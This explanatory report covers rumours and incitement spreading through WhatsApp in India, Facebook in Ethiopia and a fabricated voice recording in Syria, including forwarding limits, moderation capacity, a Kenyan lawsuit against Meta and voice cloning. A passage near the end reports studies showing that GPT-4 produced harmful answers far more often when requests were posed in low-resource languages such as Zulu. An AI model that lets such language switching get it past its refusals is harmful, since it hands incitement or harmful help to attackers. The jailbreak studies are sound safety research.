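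WhatsApp tightened its forwarding limits again during the pandemic. From 7 April 2020, users could forward a "highly forwarded" message, meaning one that had passed through a chain of at least five people, to only one chat at a time, according to MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020). In 2022 WhatsApp also capped forwarding at one group for any message already labelled "forwarded", a spokesperson told DW. This cap is close to what Banaji and colleagues had recommended three years earlier.

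WhatsApp credited its first limits with a 25% drop in forwarding worldwide. On 27 April 2020, less than three weeks after the one-chat rule began, it reported a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages. The Next Web repeated the figure in *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). A large fall is plausible, because the rule made it slower to send such messages to many people. But outsiders cannot check the number, and WhatsApp offered no comparison group, though lockdowns were changing how people used their phones.

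The 70% figure also excludes copies that lost their label. *Don't Break the Chain* analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public groups devoted to Brazilian politics. It found that 59% of the duplicates of content WhatsApp had flagged as "forwarded many times" did not carry the flag, and that users could easily get round the limits. Someone who saves a video and uploads it again starts a new chain, just as Facebook users in Myanmar made fresh copies by pasting text. To the extent that people switched to re-uploading, the 70% figure overstates the fall in viral material.

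None of these numbers is a count of attacks. In 2019, after the five-chat cap took effect, Banaji and colleagues described lynchings as an ongoing problem.

### What simulations found

de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, tested the limits independently of the company. They joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia through open invitation links and collected the images that members posted around each country's election. The Indian data covered 5,839 groups and more than 360,000 users. The researchers drew a map of each country's network by linking any two groups with a member in common.

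The researchers then modelled the spread of a message like that of an infection. The simulation starts with one randomly chosen user, who sends the message to as many groups as the limit allows. Each person in those groups sees it and has a fixed probability of becoming a spreader, who forwards it to their own groups under the same limit. This continues until the message dies out or has reached everybody. They ran the simulation with limits of 256, 20 and five chats, and with messages that ranged from barely interesting to irresistible.

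Lower limits slowed the spread roughly tenfold, and up to a hundredfold when the limit was five chats instead of the original 256. They did not stop a highly contagious message, because public groups overlap so much that it always had another route. In a simulation that used the real delays between posts and a limit of five, about 60% of users in the Indian network had seen the message within 200 minutes. In Indonesia it took more than two weeks to reach 80%.

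The speed for India is probably too high for a village rumour, because the researchers found more automated, spam-like posting in the Indian groups than in the others. Public groups also consist largely of strangers, whereas WhatsApp said nine in ten messages in India went from one person to another. De Freitas Melo and colleagues did not simulate the stricter caps of 2020 and 2022, which came later.

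Still, their result shows that a forwarding limit can delay a rumour. In Dhule the rumour had already been going round for about a week. A delay helps only if police, radio stations or village elders use it to calm people down, so a region with few of these gains less from the same limit.

### The arithmetic of reach

The simulations assumed groups of at most 256 members, which was WhatsApp's limit at the time. In November 2022 the company announced groups of up to 1,024. Multiplying the number of chats by the largest permitted group gives the most people a user could reach in one action. The figures in the table are calculated this way and do not measure how far any message has spread.

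| Rule | Chats at once | Largest group | Maximum reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2018 | 256 | 256 | 65,536 |
| Worldwide from July 2018 | 20 | 256 | 5,120 |
| India from July 2018, worldwide from January 2019 | 5 | 256 | 1,280 |
| Highly forwarded messages from April 2020 | 1 | 256 | 256 |
| Message without a "forwarded" label, groups of 1,024 | 5 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Message with a "forwarded" label, groups of 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

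Quadrupling the size of groups exactly cancelled the cut from 20 chats to five. A user who shares an unlabelled message can again reach 5,120 people in one action, as in July 2018, though the maximum before then was 65,536. The first upload matters most for a fabricated recording, because its maker sends it without a label. Anyone who forwards it after that can send it to only one group at a time, which reduces the maximum to about a fifth.

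WhatsApp groups are usually much smaller than the maximum size. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella found a median of 104 members in nearly 6,000 groups from Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state (*Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, 2026). The forwarding limits also apply to each forward separately, so a user can forward the same message again to more groups.

The same multiplication helps explain why a cap slows some messages and stops others. A message keeps growing as long as each recipient leads, on average, to more than one new recipient. With groups of 104 people and no overlap between them, a user who forwards to five groups reaches about 515 others, so the message grows if more than one recipient in 515 passes it on. Under a one-group cap, more than one in 103 must do so. A mildly amusing joke may well fall below that rate, but a more dangerous message,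 such as a warning that men are stealing children from the next village, could easily exceed it.

Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that harmful content travels further even with limits in place. About 3,500 people donated more than five million messages from their groups, from October 2023 to June 2024. The researchers could see when a message appeared in each group but not who had brought it there, so they inferred its probable path from the timing. They estimated that misinformation, hate speech and propaganda reached about five times as many people as normal messages.

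The fivefold gap is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers looked for harmful content only among messages flagged as "forwarded many times" and compared it with ordinary traffic. The fairer comparison is with harmless messages that had the same flag, and the harmful messages reached nearly twice as many people as those did. Both figures come from a sample that the researchers estimate captured about 2% of groups.

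Violent videos are especially likely to be forwarded many times. Nemani and Garimella, in *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models* (2026), studied 5.5 million messages from Uttar Pradesh between April and September 2024. About 1% carried the "forwarded many times" flag, compared with 24% of the videos that their software classed as violent. That category includes road accidents and news footage as well as fights, so most of these clips were probably not incitement, but they are the same kind of shocking material as the Dhule video.

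### How much of it is AI-made

Most of what researchers know about the content of private groups comes from people who donate their own messages. For *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2025), Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues collected messages from volunteers in 164 groups in India, 97 in Indonesia and 140 in Colombia. They sorted 1,391 messages flagged as "forwarded many times" by subject. Misinformation made up 26% of them in India, 30.5% in Indonesia and 10.5% in Colombia. One rumour in the Colombian groups, which has circulated in Latin America since 2016, claimed that escaped convicts were abducting children and included photographs of the supposed criminals.

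The 31 Indian volunteers were all Hindu men from one village in Jharkhand, a state with frequent mob violence, so the percentages describe only a small part of India. The researchers also had no category for AI-made material. Their study shows that false messages were common in private groups, but not how many of them involved AI.

Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* examined more than 2,000 viral items that about 400 people in rural northern and central India had received between August and October 2023. Fewer than a dozen, or under 0.6%, were recognisably AI-made. They included invented pictures of a new railway station in Ayodhya and a video of a muscular Hindu monk lip-syncing a speech against Muslims. Garimella had no reliable way to spot AI-written text, so the count covers mainly images and videos. During the 2024 general election, Garimella told the news site Context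 that "maybe 1%" of the content researchers had seen was AI-generated. The claim that AI accounts for about 1% of Indian WhatsApp content usually comes from this remark, which was an informal estimate from an unrepresentative sample.

The low share made sense in 2023. Garimella points out that the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had spent more than a decade building a network of people to make and distribute content, and that distributing it was harder than making it. Old pictures were also free. Much of the misleading material about Gaza in the sample was real images from elsewhere, including the war in Syria, which the makers of the kidnapping video had also drawn on.

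AI tools have improved greatly since then, and newer counts are higher. Chowdhury (2026), in *BOOM Annual Report 2025*, reports that 219 of the 1,067 fact-checks (20.5%) published in 2025 by the Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM concerned AI-generated content, up from 8.35% in 2024. This does not mean that AI's share of WhatsApp traffic rose from 1% to 20%, because fact-checkers choose what to examine, and a striking deepfake is more likely to catch their attention than a dull lie. BOOM's figures do suggest that AI's share grew quickly between 2024 and 2025.

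Data from X show a similar pattern. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tracked Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to posts. Real pictures with false captions, like those in the Dhule video, remained the largest category, although notes about AI-generated images and videos rose steadily, and faster in recent months, particularly for videos. X is a public network, so the mix on WhatsApp could be different. The counts from inside private groups stop at 2024, so the 1% figure may no longer hold.

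### Many versions of one rumour

Even a new count might miss much of the AI-made material, because both WhatsApp and the researchers have relied on tracking copies of the same file. WhatsApp measures the length of a message's forwarding chain. Once the chain is long enough, WhatsApp flags the message and limits forwarding to one chat at a time, and the message becomes eligible for studies like Garimella's.

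If somebody in Dhule had made a hundred kidnapping videos instead of one, each could have had a different child, a different village name and a narrator with the right local accent. If each video had reached three groups, the rumour would have reached 300, but any single video might not have spread far enough to be flagged. Without a flag, users would see no warning that the message had spread widely, the strictest forwarding limit would never apply, and a researcher who collected only flagged messages would find nothing. Making the videos would have taken a lot of editing in 2018, but a few people could now do it in an afternoon.

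The example is hypothetical and would probably be harder to carry out than it sounds. Somebody would still have to get the versions into 300 groups, and the BJP's experience suggests that this takes many people whom group members trust. A militia with members in many villages could do this more easily than a lone prankster. Using many versions also adds a risk, since neighbours who compare two of them may notice that the details differ.

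Better matching would only partly help. Liu and colleagues used software that recognises a picture even after someone has cropped or compressed it, because the altered copy still looks almost the same. Two pictures that AI has generated separately may share only their subject, so the software could miss the link between them. Nemani and Garimella tried a more promising method. They had AI models describe every image and video in words, then matched the descriptions with television news stories by meaning. The same approach could in principle group a hundred kidnapping videos as one rumour.

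Judging whether a rumour is false or dangerous was harder. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, the models scored 0.67 at recognising political messages but only 0.26 at recognising misleading ones, or 0.54 after the researchers corrected for how rare such messages were. The tests were run in late 2025, and newer models may do better. The method also needs readable messages, which researchers get from volunteers and WhatsApp gets only from user reports. Neither source would have supplied them in time in a village like Rainpada, where the crowd formed in 40 minutes.

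## Ethiopia, from 2020: Facebook posts in languages few moderators read

The crowd in Rainpada formed in 40 minutes, but in Bahir Dar, a city in northern Ethiopia, 25 days passed between the first Facebook post against a chemistry professor and his murder. His son spent most of that time asking Facebook to take the posts down. The posts were public, broke the platform's rules, and did not require generative AI to write. Moderators had the time and access they would lack in a closed group, but only about 25 people reviewed posts from the whole of Ethiopia.

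### The posts about Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare Abrha taught at Bahir Dar University, where he was well respected. He was Tigrayan, and Bahir Dar is the capital of the Amhara region, whose forces were fighting alongside the federal government against the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that ran neighbouring Tigray. Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) describes two posts about him on "BDU Staff", an anonymous Facebook page with more than 50,000 followers. The first, on 9 October 2021, published his photograph and claimed that he was "hiding" at the university and had carried out "abuses". The second, the next day, named his neighbourhood and accused him of helping with massacres and TPLF raids and of stealing huge sums of money.

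Commenters called him a snake. Some complained that the posts only served to warn him, and urged others to go and get him at his house. Neighbours who had been friendly began to avoid the couple.

His son, Abrham Meareg, learned of the posts from a friend. From 14 October he reported them repeatedly through Facebook's ordinary reporting tool and got no reply. On 3 November a group of men followed the professor home from the university and shot him in the legs and chest. According to the lawsuit his son later filed, the professor lay in the street for seven hours while the gunmen threatened to shoot anyone who helped him.

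Facebook replied on 11 November, eight days after the killing and four weeks after the first report. Goldberg (2026), in *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’*, reports that Facebook agreed with Abrham that the posts violated its standards. So the rules were adequate, but Facebook took too long to apply them. Abrham says one of the posts was still circulating in December 2022.

It is harder to establish how much the posts contributed to the murder. Neighbours told Abrham that the killers kept mentioning the Facebook post as they turned people away. Police told the professor's widow, Nigist Hailu, that the attackers had called him "junta", a word commenters had also used. Both accounts are second-hand. The war would have endangered a prominent Tigrayan in Bahir Dar even without Facebook, and Amhara militants later took over the family's house, so some people may have had other motives.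 The page certainly published the professor's face, workplace and neighbourhood to 50,000 followers. Deleting the posts on 14 October would have kept new readers from seeing them in the 20 days before the murder, though it would not have made earlier readers forget them.

A second case in Amnesty International's report would have been difficult even for a moderator who saw the posts promptly. In December 2020 several pages, some presenting themselves as news outlets, accused Itsay Assefa, a businessman in the Oromia region, of supporting the Oromo Liberation Army, an insurgent group. One post named him and eight other people, gave their occupations, and asked readers to pass the information to the intelligence service and the regional police. It warned of a coming massacre but did not tell anyone to attack those named. A reviewer in another country could easily have taken it for a tip-off.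 In late 2022 men whom the family believed to be from Fano, an Amhara militia, killed Itsay and his younger son at home. Relatives who were there told his daughter that the killers repeated the accusations from the posts, which had been online for about two years.

### A war with a government campaign

War broke out between federal forces and the TPLF on 4 November 2020 and later spread from Tigray into Amhara and Afar. Amnesty International cites an estimate of up to 600,000 civilian deaths and reports extreme brutality by all sides. A peace agreement signed in Pretoria in November 2022 ended the war, but the truce in Tigray has since collapsed, according to *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026).

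Fewer than 10% of Ethiopians use Facebook, but people went to it for news of the areas at war because Ethiopian media carried little or no coverage of them. Befekadu Hailu, who runs an Ethiopian digital rights organisation, told Amnesty International that journalists got their information there too. Rumours on the platform could therefore reach people who had never used it.

An earlier warning came in June 2020, when calls for revenge spread on Facebook after the murder of Hachalu Hundessa, a popular Oromo singer and activist. Mobs carried out a wave of brutal attacks. Digital rights groups wrote to the company that month, asking it to stop recommending posts that incited violence, temporarily restrict sharing and assess its effect on human rights in Ethiopia. Facebook soon translated its rules into Amharic, the federal government's working language, for the first time.

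Some of the hostile material came from the government. In July 2021 the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, posted on Facebook that Tigray's forces were "weeds" and a "cancer". Users shared the post more than 8,000 times, and it was still online in October 2023. Abiy was writing about an enemy army, but Amnesty International argues that language of this kind taught people to see Tigrayan civilians as a threat too. Lucy Kassa, an Ethiopian journalist who had fled to Nairobi, had to flee again after a government account with hundreds of thousands of followers published her photograph and called for her arrest.

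These posts were part of a larger effort. Schroeder and colleagues review research on how the government and its supporters used Twitter during the war. At home they portrayed the TPLF as a threat to the country's existence, and abroad they dismissed Western criticism as neo-colonial. Ethiopians living overseas repeated these messages, so outsiders could not easily tell an organised campaign from sincere support. The state has since built what researchers call a "media army" of officials, paid activists and influencers to fill people's feeds with its preferred subjects, and it still uses older methods such as censorship and internet cuts. State communicators have also adopted the vocabulary of fact-checking, which makes people less likely to believe independent fact-checkers.

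Generative AI appeared in this campaign only recently, and for a different purpose. Ethiopia has no coast, and its government wants access to the Red Sea. AI-made images, videos, music and synthetic voices promoting that ambition have circulated on X and TikTok, and former officials have shared some of them. This is nationalist propaganda, which is very different from publishing a professor's neighbourhood. Schroeder and colleagues forecast that AI will make the existing network cheaper to run and help it address Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and English speakers separately.

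A UN-appointed commission of experts concluded in October 2023 that hate speech, particularly online, had raised tensions between communities and made people targets. Like the UN's investigators in Myanmar, the commission called for an independent inquiry into how much online material had contributed to the violence.

### What Facebook knew about its own coverage

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked a large collection of internal documents that describe the company's moderation capacity in Ethiopia in unusual detail. Moderation at Facebook's scale relies on classifiers, programs trained on labelled examples to flag probable violations, and on human reviewers who judge what the software or users have flagged. In 2020 Facebook had no hate speech classifier for Ethiopia, although it had designated the country at risk. Its automated removal system could not read the local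 typeface. Staff also noted that language barriers stopped Ethiopian users from reporting posts, a problem the company had already encountered in Myanmar.

In the first half of 2021, several months into the war, Facebook put Amharic and Oromo on a list of more than a dozen languages in which it planned to expand automated detection. Another document from that year rated Ethiopia at "dire" risk of violence and scored the company's capacity to deal with inciting content there at zero out of three. An employee wrote that Facebook lacked human review capacity ahead of the 2021 election.

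The leak also revealed a disagreement about what to do with posts that Facebook did not delete. Staff had worked on "soft actions", measures short of removal such as showing a post to fewer people. These need less certainty than a deletion, so they suit a company that cannot read a language well. But they can also reduce comments and shares, which Facebook tracked through a measure called "meaningful social interactions". One author reported that Mark Zuckerberg did not want to apply soft actions broadly, and that the company would not launch them if they lowered that measure too much. Ethiopia was to get only temporary experiments.

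The human reviewers worked in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing company that had never moderated content before taking the contract in 2019. About 25 of them covered Ethiopia, which had 117 million people and 85 languages. They could read Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya. If fewer than a tenth of Ethiopians used Facebook, there were at most about 470,000 users per reviewer. Myanmar had 330,000 per reviewer in August 2018. Former moderators said managers expected them to judge each item in 50 to 55 seconds.

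Moderators who spoke the language still lacked the authority to act on what they knew. A reviewer whom Amnesty International calls Taye said that when new words were used against Tigrayans, moderators reported them to quality analysts, who passed them on to specialists in Ireland. An answer could take months. Local organisations in the company's "trusted partner" scheme, which gave them a direct line for reporting dangerous posts, were also dissatisfied. According to Gathimba, one partner recalled staff replying that Facebook was not an arbiter of truth. Staff were confusing falsehood with incitement, because a moderator does not have to settle whether a professor stole money before removing a post that directs angry people to his neighbourhood.

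### The advertisement tests

Context's *Courts push back on Meta's legal strategy* describes a test of how well Facebook recognised hate speech in Amharic. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness, the legal non-profit Foxglove and the independent researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen submitted 12 advertisements calling for the killing of members of Ethiopia's main ethnic groups. Facebook approved all 12. After the researchers told the company, it agreed that it should not have approved them and pointed to its investment in Amharic. A week later they submitted two more, and Facebook approved those as well. The researchers withdrew every advertisement before any user could see it.

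Fourteen advertisements are too few to yield an error rate, and the researchers deliberately chose blatant examples. But blatant examples are easier to detect, and Facebook checks advertisements before they run, whereas it mostly checks ordinary posts after users have seen them. A system that let these advertisements through would be unlikely to catch the post about Itsay Assefa, which accused named people of helping insurgents but did not openly call for violence.

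Meta, Facebook's parent company, published an account of its work in Ethiopia on 9 November 2021, six days after Meareg's death and two days before it answered his son. In September 2023 it told Amnesty International that it could now review content in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, that it had invested in automated detection in 2021, and that it had hired more Ethiopians and simplified its reporting tools. It rejected Amnesty's findings and, citing pending litigation, declined to go into detail. The four languages are the most widely spoken in the country, so they cover far more people than four out of 85 languages would suggest. But Meta has not shown how quickly it acts on reports in any of them.

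### The case against Meta in Kenya

Abrham Meareg filed his lawsuit in Nairobi on 14 December 2022 because Facebook had moderated Ethiopian posts there. His fellow petitioners are Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, and Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian who worked for Amnesty International in Kenya. After a report on a massacre in Axum leaked in February 2021, pro-government users called for people to hunt Tekle down. He cannot safely return to Ethiopia. When he reported posts, Facebook either did not respond or replied much later that the posts broke no rule.

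They allege that Facebook's recommendation software promoted incitement, that the company's failure to remove it led to deaths, and that the company discriminated against African users by protecting them less well than people elsewhere. The claim is partly about AI, because the recommendation software uses an older kind of AI than chatbots to predict which posts will hold a user's attention.

Meta asked the court to strike out the petition, arguing that it was really a contract dispute, since users accept terms that send disputes to American courts; that Kenya's constitution does not apply abroad; and that Meta had no employees in Kenya. Sama had stopped moderating for Meta in March 2023, three months after the petition was filed. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* describes how hard it was to serve Meta with the court papers. The court could not establish a Kenyan address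 for the company and in April 2023 allowed the petitioners to deliver the papers in California.

On 3 April 2025, the High Court of Kenya rejected Meta's arguments in *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025). The judge held that a Kenyan court could examine whether what content moderators did or failed to do in Kenya had affected human rights elsewhere. The judge also found that the case raised substantial questions of law and sent it to the Chief Justice, who must assign at least three judges. Kenyan courts strike out a petition only if it is plainly hopeless, so the ruling did not decide whether Facebook contributed to the murder.

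Meta appealed, and almost four years after the filing, no court has heard the substance of the case. More than 1,300 days after the filing, Foxglove, which supports the petitioners, wrote in *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop* that it expected a result within months. In mid-October 2026 it was still waiting for the Court of Appeal. Meanwhile the petitioners asked the High Court to admit new evidence, and the court scheduled Meta's objections for 12 November 2026.

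Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* (2025) lists what the petitioners want a judgment to compel:

- a formal apology for the murder
- a fund for victims of incitement on Facebook, provisionally 300 billion Kenyan shillings (about $2.4 billion), of which 50 billion is for harm from sponsored posts
- changes to the algorithm, so that it stops promoting viral hate and demotes death threats and posts that expose people's addresses, starting with the emergency measures Facebook used after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021
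- enough moderators for East and Southern Africa, and for Ethiopia in particular

Other accounts put the fund at $1.6 billion or $2 billion. The emergency measures may be the most useful item for a country at risk, because Facebook has already built them and can use them without understanding every post.

Meta might not comply even if it lost. The company has users and advertisers in Kenya, which gives a court there some leverage, but most of its money is elsewhere, and American courts might refuse to enforce a judgment that conflicts with the protection platforms have under US law. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government, which wants outsourcing jobs, has in effect taken Meta's side. The ruling found that Kenya has jurisdiction because moderators worked in Nairobi, which gives companies that want to avoid African courts a reason to keep reviewers far from the places they are meant to understand.

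### The double asymmetry

Languages such as Tigrinya, Oromo and Hausa are low-resource languages, meaning that they have little digital text and few trained reviewers, so software handles them poorly. Schroeder and colleagues describe the result as a double asymmetry. Poor language support hinders fully automated campaigns, because factual and cultural mistakes expose their fake personas. It also hinders automated moderation, fact-checking and the detection of coordinated accounts, which depend on the same scarce data.

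Attackers can make up for a model's poor Tigrinya more easily than moderators can. Suppose a model drafts 100 Tigrinya posts and 80 of them sound foreign. One native speaker can read them all in an hour and publish the other 20. Now suppose a classifier misses 80 of every 100 inciting posts. Those 80 are scattered among hundreds of thousands of harmless posts, and somebody would have to read everything to find them. Attackers can also mix languages within a post, translate into a regional or colonial language that models handle well, or put the message into a picture or a recording. For these reasons Schroeder and colleagues expect people and AI to work together in such campaigns before fully automated ones become common, and Ethiopia's media army already has the people to do this.

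Poor data also leads classifiers to remove legitimate posts and miss abusive ones. During the war, "junta" became a term of abuse for Tigrayans, and the men who killed Meareg reportedly used it, but it is also the ordinary word for a military government. A filter would either delete news reports by blocking the word or miss much of the abuse by ignoring it. People also called Tigrayans "daytime hyenas", which a classifier trained on English insults would be unlikely to recognise. Such phrases spread within weeks, and Taye's account suggests that Facebook needed months to act on one.

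### Measuring classifiers and refusals

The evaluations that Schroeder and colleagues review, including work from 2025 and 2026, found large and uneven gaps between English and African languages in classification, reasoning and text generation. One cause is that models split text into short pieces, and they do this badly for scripts and languages that are rare in the training data. For hate speech, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) built *AfriHate*, a collection of Twitter posts in 15 African languages, among them Amharic, Hausa, Oromo, Somali, Swahili and Tigrinya. Native speakers who knew the local culture labelled each post as hateful, abusive or neither. How well models reproduced these labels depended heavily on the language. Models trained on several languages at once did better where examples were scarce, so a company does not have to start from scratch each time it adds a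 language.

Older chatbots, at least, also refused harmful requests less reliably in such languages. Yong, Menghini and Bach, in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), put 520 harmful requests to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. It complied with fewer than 1% of them in English and about 53% in Zulu. Deng, Zhang and colleagues, in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 with 315 harmful requests in several languages. Harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages (those with little text available for training), including Swahili, as in high-resource ones. The most likely explanation is that developers had trained the models to refuse mainly with English examples, while the models had picked up some ability in other languages from the web.

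These results are three years old and a poor guide to how current models respond in Amharic or Hausa, because developers can train refusals in more languages once they know about the gap. The results also matter less for organised users, such as the Nigerian insurgents who use chatbots, because they can ask in English and have a member translate.

For incitement, though, missing context may be a bigger problem than the language of the request. The first BDU Staff post announced that a lecturer was hiding at a university and had committed abuses. A model asked to write that notice might readily produce it in perfect English or Amharic. Recognizing the danger would require knowing that Bahir Dar is an Amhara city, that the lecturer is Tigrayan, and that a war is under way.

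## Syria, 2025: a fabricated voice recording and the killings that followed

In April 2025, a voice recording that insulted the Prophet Muhammad circulated in Syria under the name of Marwan Kiwan, a Druze cleric, and gunmen attacked whole towns where Druze lived. The Druze are a religious minority of about 700,000 people in Syria whose faith diverged from Shia Islam centuries ago. Kiwan said the voice was not his, and the interior ministry backed him, but more than 80 people died within a week. Nobody has established whether AI produced the recording.

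### A new government and many armed groups

In December 2024 a rebel coalition led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham overthrew President Bashar al-Assad. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became interim president. Former rebels filled the new army and security forces, but the government did not control everyone who was armed. In March 2025, after clashes with Assad loyalists on the coast, revenge attacks killed hundreds of civilians, mostly Alawites, the minority to which Assad belongs.

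Jaramana, a mostly Druze and Christian suburb of Damascus, had its own armed guards. After clashes there in February, the government and local leaders set up a joint force in which Druze residents served under the interior ministry. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria's *International Human Rights Law and International Humanitarian Law violations committed* (2026) is the fullest account of how that arrangement broke down. It draws on more than 400 interviews but deals mainly with worse violence in July.

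### From the recording to the first shots

Reports differ on when the recording spread. The Media Line's *Syria Probes Viral Blasphemous Audio as Sectarian Unrest Turns Deadly* (2025) says it went viral late on Saturday 26 April. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Fake Audio Sparks Deadly Sectarian Clashes Near Damascus* (2025) dates its spread to the night between Sunday and Monday. Journalists and UN investigators write that it spread on social media but do not name an app. Vacher's *'I feel like they've stolen our revolution'* (2025) mentions WhatsApp, but only because a Jaramana resident followed the later fighting through her neighbourhood's group.

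Protests broke out in several cities before the fighting began, according to The New Arab's *Deadly clashes in Syria's Jaramana after audio recording insulting Prophet Muhammad circulates* (2025), and there was unrest in university dormitories in Damascus and Homs. The Kurdish news outlet Rudaw reported that some people in Hama called for the extermination of the Druze. Sanadiki (2025) reported in *At least 10 killed in Syria after clashes sparked by audio clip* that Kiwan posted a video denying he had made the recording and blaming an "evil man" who wanted to set Syrians against each other.

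The interior ministry announced an investigation and said its first findings showed that Kiwan was not responsible, though it may have said this only after the shooting started. The Commission mentions this finding before it describes the first attack, but *On Manipulating Civil Peace Through Offending the Status of Prophethood* (2025), a response to the ministry by the Syrian Future Movement, a political party, dates the ministry's statement to 29 April.

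At about 2 a.m., armed men approached a checkpoint at the entrance to Jaramana and argued with the Druze guards about the recording, according to New Lines Magazine's *Syria's Druze Are Wary in the Wake of Attacks*. Some witnesses said the men wore the clothing of government security forces, and others said they came from Mleiha, a nearby suburb. New Lines dates the argument to 28 April, but most other accounts place the first fighting on the night of 28–29 April.

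The Commission describes the first shots differently. A Druze member of the security forces went to a meeting near a checkpoint and saw non-Druze colleagues wave through several armed men on motorbikes. The men identified him as Druze and opened fire, wounding him and killing two of his Druze colleagues and a civilian. Residents told Asharq Al-Awsat that a hardline group had also fired mortars from the direction of Mleiha.

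One mother told AFP that the gunfire went on all night and grew worse at dawn, while she tried to distract her children with television and videos on her phone (*Syrians in Damascus suburb in fear after sectarian violence*, 2025). On Tuesday the government and local leaders negotiated a new joint security arrangement for Jaramana, which still held when the Commission wrote its report. By then the fighting had moved elsewhere.

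### Sahnaya, Suwayda and the death toll

In Ashrafiyat Sahnaya, about 13 kilometres south-west of Jaramana, Druze fighters shared a checkpoint with Sunni fighters displaced by the civil war. Early on Tuesday the two groups started shooting at each other. An evening truce collapsed when tribal fighters and other armed groups arrived to help the Sunni side.

Witnesses told the Commission that security forces, soldiers and irregular fighters entered the town on Wednesday 30 April. Armed men marched through the streets chanting sectarian slogans. Others raided houses, stole cash and gold, and killed Druze civilians. They took a former mayor and his adult son from their home with their hands tied, and the two men's bodies were found the next day.

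That same day, a convoy left Suwayda, the mainly Druze province to the south, to help. Attackers ambushed it, and up to 48 people, probably mostly fighters, died in the ambush and the clashes that followed. Fighting then reached Sura al-Kabira, the first large village in the province, where about 15 houses burned. Israel, which had promised to protect the Druze, bombed targets in and around Damascus between 30 April and 3 May. An agreement on 1 May reduced the fighting but did not end it.

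The death counts differ because they cover different dates and places. For the first night in Jaramana, Sanadiki cited one count of 10 dead and another of 11, while Dawn's *14 killed as security forces, Druze clash in Syria* (2025) reported the deaths of seven soldiers and seven Druze fighters. Rudaw (2025) reported that a war monitor had counted 18 dead near Damascus by Wednesday. For the whole episode, DW's *Latest deadly violence in Syria* (2025) reports more than 80 dead, citing local authorities, and Vacher and New Lines each report more than 100. The EU's asylum agency, the EUAA, cites 134 dead, made up of 88 Druze fighters, 14 civilians and 32 members of government forces and allied units.

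The Commission gives no total, but its figures for Jaramana (18, if none of its categories overlap), Ashrafiyat Sahnaya (at least 40) and the convoy (30 to 48) add up to between 88 and 106, not counting the dead of Sura al-Kabira. That makes the higher counts more believable than the lower ones. The split between fighters and civilians is less reliable, because many residents took up arms to defend their own streets.

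### Who made the recording

In February 2026 an activist who is not Druze wrote on social media that he had created the recording. He said he had deleted it from his accounts and that others had spread it widely. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria kept a copy of his post but does not endorse his claim or explain how he might have made the recording. If he is telling the truth, he may have used a voice-cloning tool or just spoken into a phone.

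The interior ministry's investigation did not publicly settle the matter at the time. The Media Line reported that technicians were comparing the voice with known databases, and an official said they were still trying to identify the speaker. North Press' *Druze religious authority condemns armed attack in southern Damascus* reports that the ministry had confirmed a fabrication. Rudaw quoted a more cautious ministry statement that preliminary findings "do not conclusively link" Kiwan to the recording. The safest description is the Commission's finding that somebody wrongly attributed the recording to him.

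The case still belongs in a threat model for AI misuse, because a cloned voice would have set off the same events under the same conditions. It is also a reason not to overstate AI's role, since about a hundred people died and AI contributed nothing if the activist just spoke into a phone.

Another recording of unknown origin circulated in Syria the same month, on 19 April. In it, Hiba Ezzideen Al-Hajji, a women's rights activist, appeared to criticise the full face covering that some women in Idlib wore. The recording set off a wave of abuse against her, her family and her organisation, according to *Syria*, a communication from the UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders. She posted an explanatory video the next day.

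### Why a voice recording suits this use

Cloning a voice now takes little skill. Developers train a model on speech from thousands of people so that it learns to separate a speaker's pitch, timbre, accent and rhythm from the words. A user then uploads a short sample of someone's speech and types a text, which the model reads in that person's voice. Other tools change the voice in an existing recording but keep the original speaker's dialect and tone, including anger.

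In 2023 Microsoft researchers presented a model that could clone a voice from a three-second sample. Commercial services usually ask for a longer sample and charge a few dollars a month, while open-weight models are free to anyone with a computer that can run them. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, found in 2025 that four of the six voice-cloning products it examined had no technical safeguard to check that the speaker had consented. A preacher who posts sermons has already published far more speech than any of these tools need. The Guardian (2025) reported on extremists' use of cloned voices in propaganda.

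Fake audio gives people fewer clues than fake video, which may show lips or hands moving wrongly. Messaging apps compress voice notes and phone speakers lose more detail, so a small flaw in a cloned voice can pass for a bad recording. People also expect poor sound from a clip supposedly recorded in secret.

Mai, Bray and colleagues tested whether people can recognise fake speech in *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023). Their 529 participants, who listened in English or Mandarin, recognised it 73% of the time. The participants knew that some clips were fake, unlike someone who receives a recording in a family WhatsApp group, and voice models have improved since. Detection software also has trouble with compressed and forwarded files.

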